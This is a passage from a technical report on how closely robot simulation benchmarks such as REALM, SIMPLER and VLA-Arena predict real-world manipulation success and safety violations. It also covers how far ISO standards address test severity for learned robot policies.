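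A simulator that matches the physical robot on one outcome or task may not match it on another. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in 12 matched cases, with 30 attempts per case in simulation and 30 on the physical robot. Task success in the two settings correlated at 0.91, but the rate of safety violations correlated at only 0.09. The same kind of accident, such as knocking over an object before opening a drawer, occurred in both settings, but the simulator did not predict how often. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, but its evidence for opening and closing things is less certain because there were fewer real attempts.

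For robustness tests, the simulator also has to predict which perturbation does the most damage. In the boat tests, the rankings of the 14 conditions by effort in simulation and on the water had a correlation of 0.95, and the same four conditions required the most effort in both. This agreement helps testers decide which faults to investigate first on hardware.

A robot can succeed in two attempts by following different paths, so Yang and colleagues' *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* proposes comparing paths as well as success rates. It also proposes using the simulated score to estimate the probability that the real success rate exceeds a required level, which would be more useful to a buyer than a correlation.

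### REALM's evidence and its limits

In 2024, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks checked with more than 1,500 paired evaluations. In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to more skills and perturbations for vision-language-action models (VLAs). They rebuilt the real robot's controller in simulation and adjusted 14 friction and inertia values until three replayed motions closely matched those of the real arm.

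They then compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated attempts, using three VLAs on seven tasks under five visual and behavioural perturbations. Each attempt earned partial credit for stages such as reaching, grasping and lifting. The simulated and real scores were strongly correlated overall and under each perturbation, with $p < 0.001$. The $p$-value is strong evidence of an association, but it doesn't show that the simulator predicts the right success rate.

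The comparison used one type of robot arm, and Sedlacek and colleagues note that some models did so badly on certain tasks that most perturbations were uninformative. REALM's 15 perturbations include object mass but not delay, actuator noise or surface friction. A simulator can match reality when the lighting changes and still be wrong about the effect of a delayed command, so the correlation is not evidence that simulated tests of those three are accurate.

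*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) later compared REALM with two other benchmarks, using five VLAs and nine tasks. To find which perturbation did the most damage, the researchers rescaled each policy's success rates $S_d$ under the different perturbations $d$:

$$I_d = \frac{S_{\max} - S_d}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}.$$

The least harmful perturbation scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. The table gives each perturbation's average score across the policies and the average rank correlation with the real results.

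| Setting | Rank correlation | Appearance | Wording | Layout | New object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | – | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | Not tested |

REALM agreed best with the real robot on both counts. A developer using VLA-Arena would have concluded that layout was the main weakness, but unfamiliar objects caused more failures on the real robot. The rescaling hides the size of the losses, because the worst perturbation scores 1 whether the policy loses 5 points or 50. The ranking on the real robot is also uncertain, because each policy had only five attempts per task and perturbation. That gives at most 45 attempts per perturbation over the nine tasks, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±15 points.

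Fine-tuning the policies on a little data from REALM raised the rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.88, but the researchers warn that too much fine-tuning can hide how poorly a policy generalises. Fine-tuning also changes the network, so if the owner plans to install the original, the tester needs results for that version too.

### What safety and performance standards cover

Some established standards specify the load during a test. ISO 9283, a performance standard for industrial arms, calls for accuracy and repeatability tests at the full rated load, with optional tests at a lower one. These tests check whether an arm returns to commanded positions, so an arm could pass them even if its policy sends it to the wrong place when a block moves.

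Standards for walking robots are at an earlier stage. As of June 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a committee draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, on the safety of industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. It covers legged and wheeled robots in workplaces closed to the public, in their intended use and under foreseeable misuse. It excludes robots in homes, on boats, and in severe conditions such as freezers. A separate ISO working draft covers other industrial mobile robots, and EN ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks.

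The published scopes of the two drafts define robots, places and hazards. They don't specify the push size, floor friction or command delay a tester should apply, and they don't mention learned policies or address retraining, which can change a robot's behaviour without changing any of its parts. Until a standard settles these points, a manufacturer has to choose and justify its own test severities, and should repeat the tests whenever it installs a new version of the policy.
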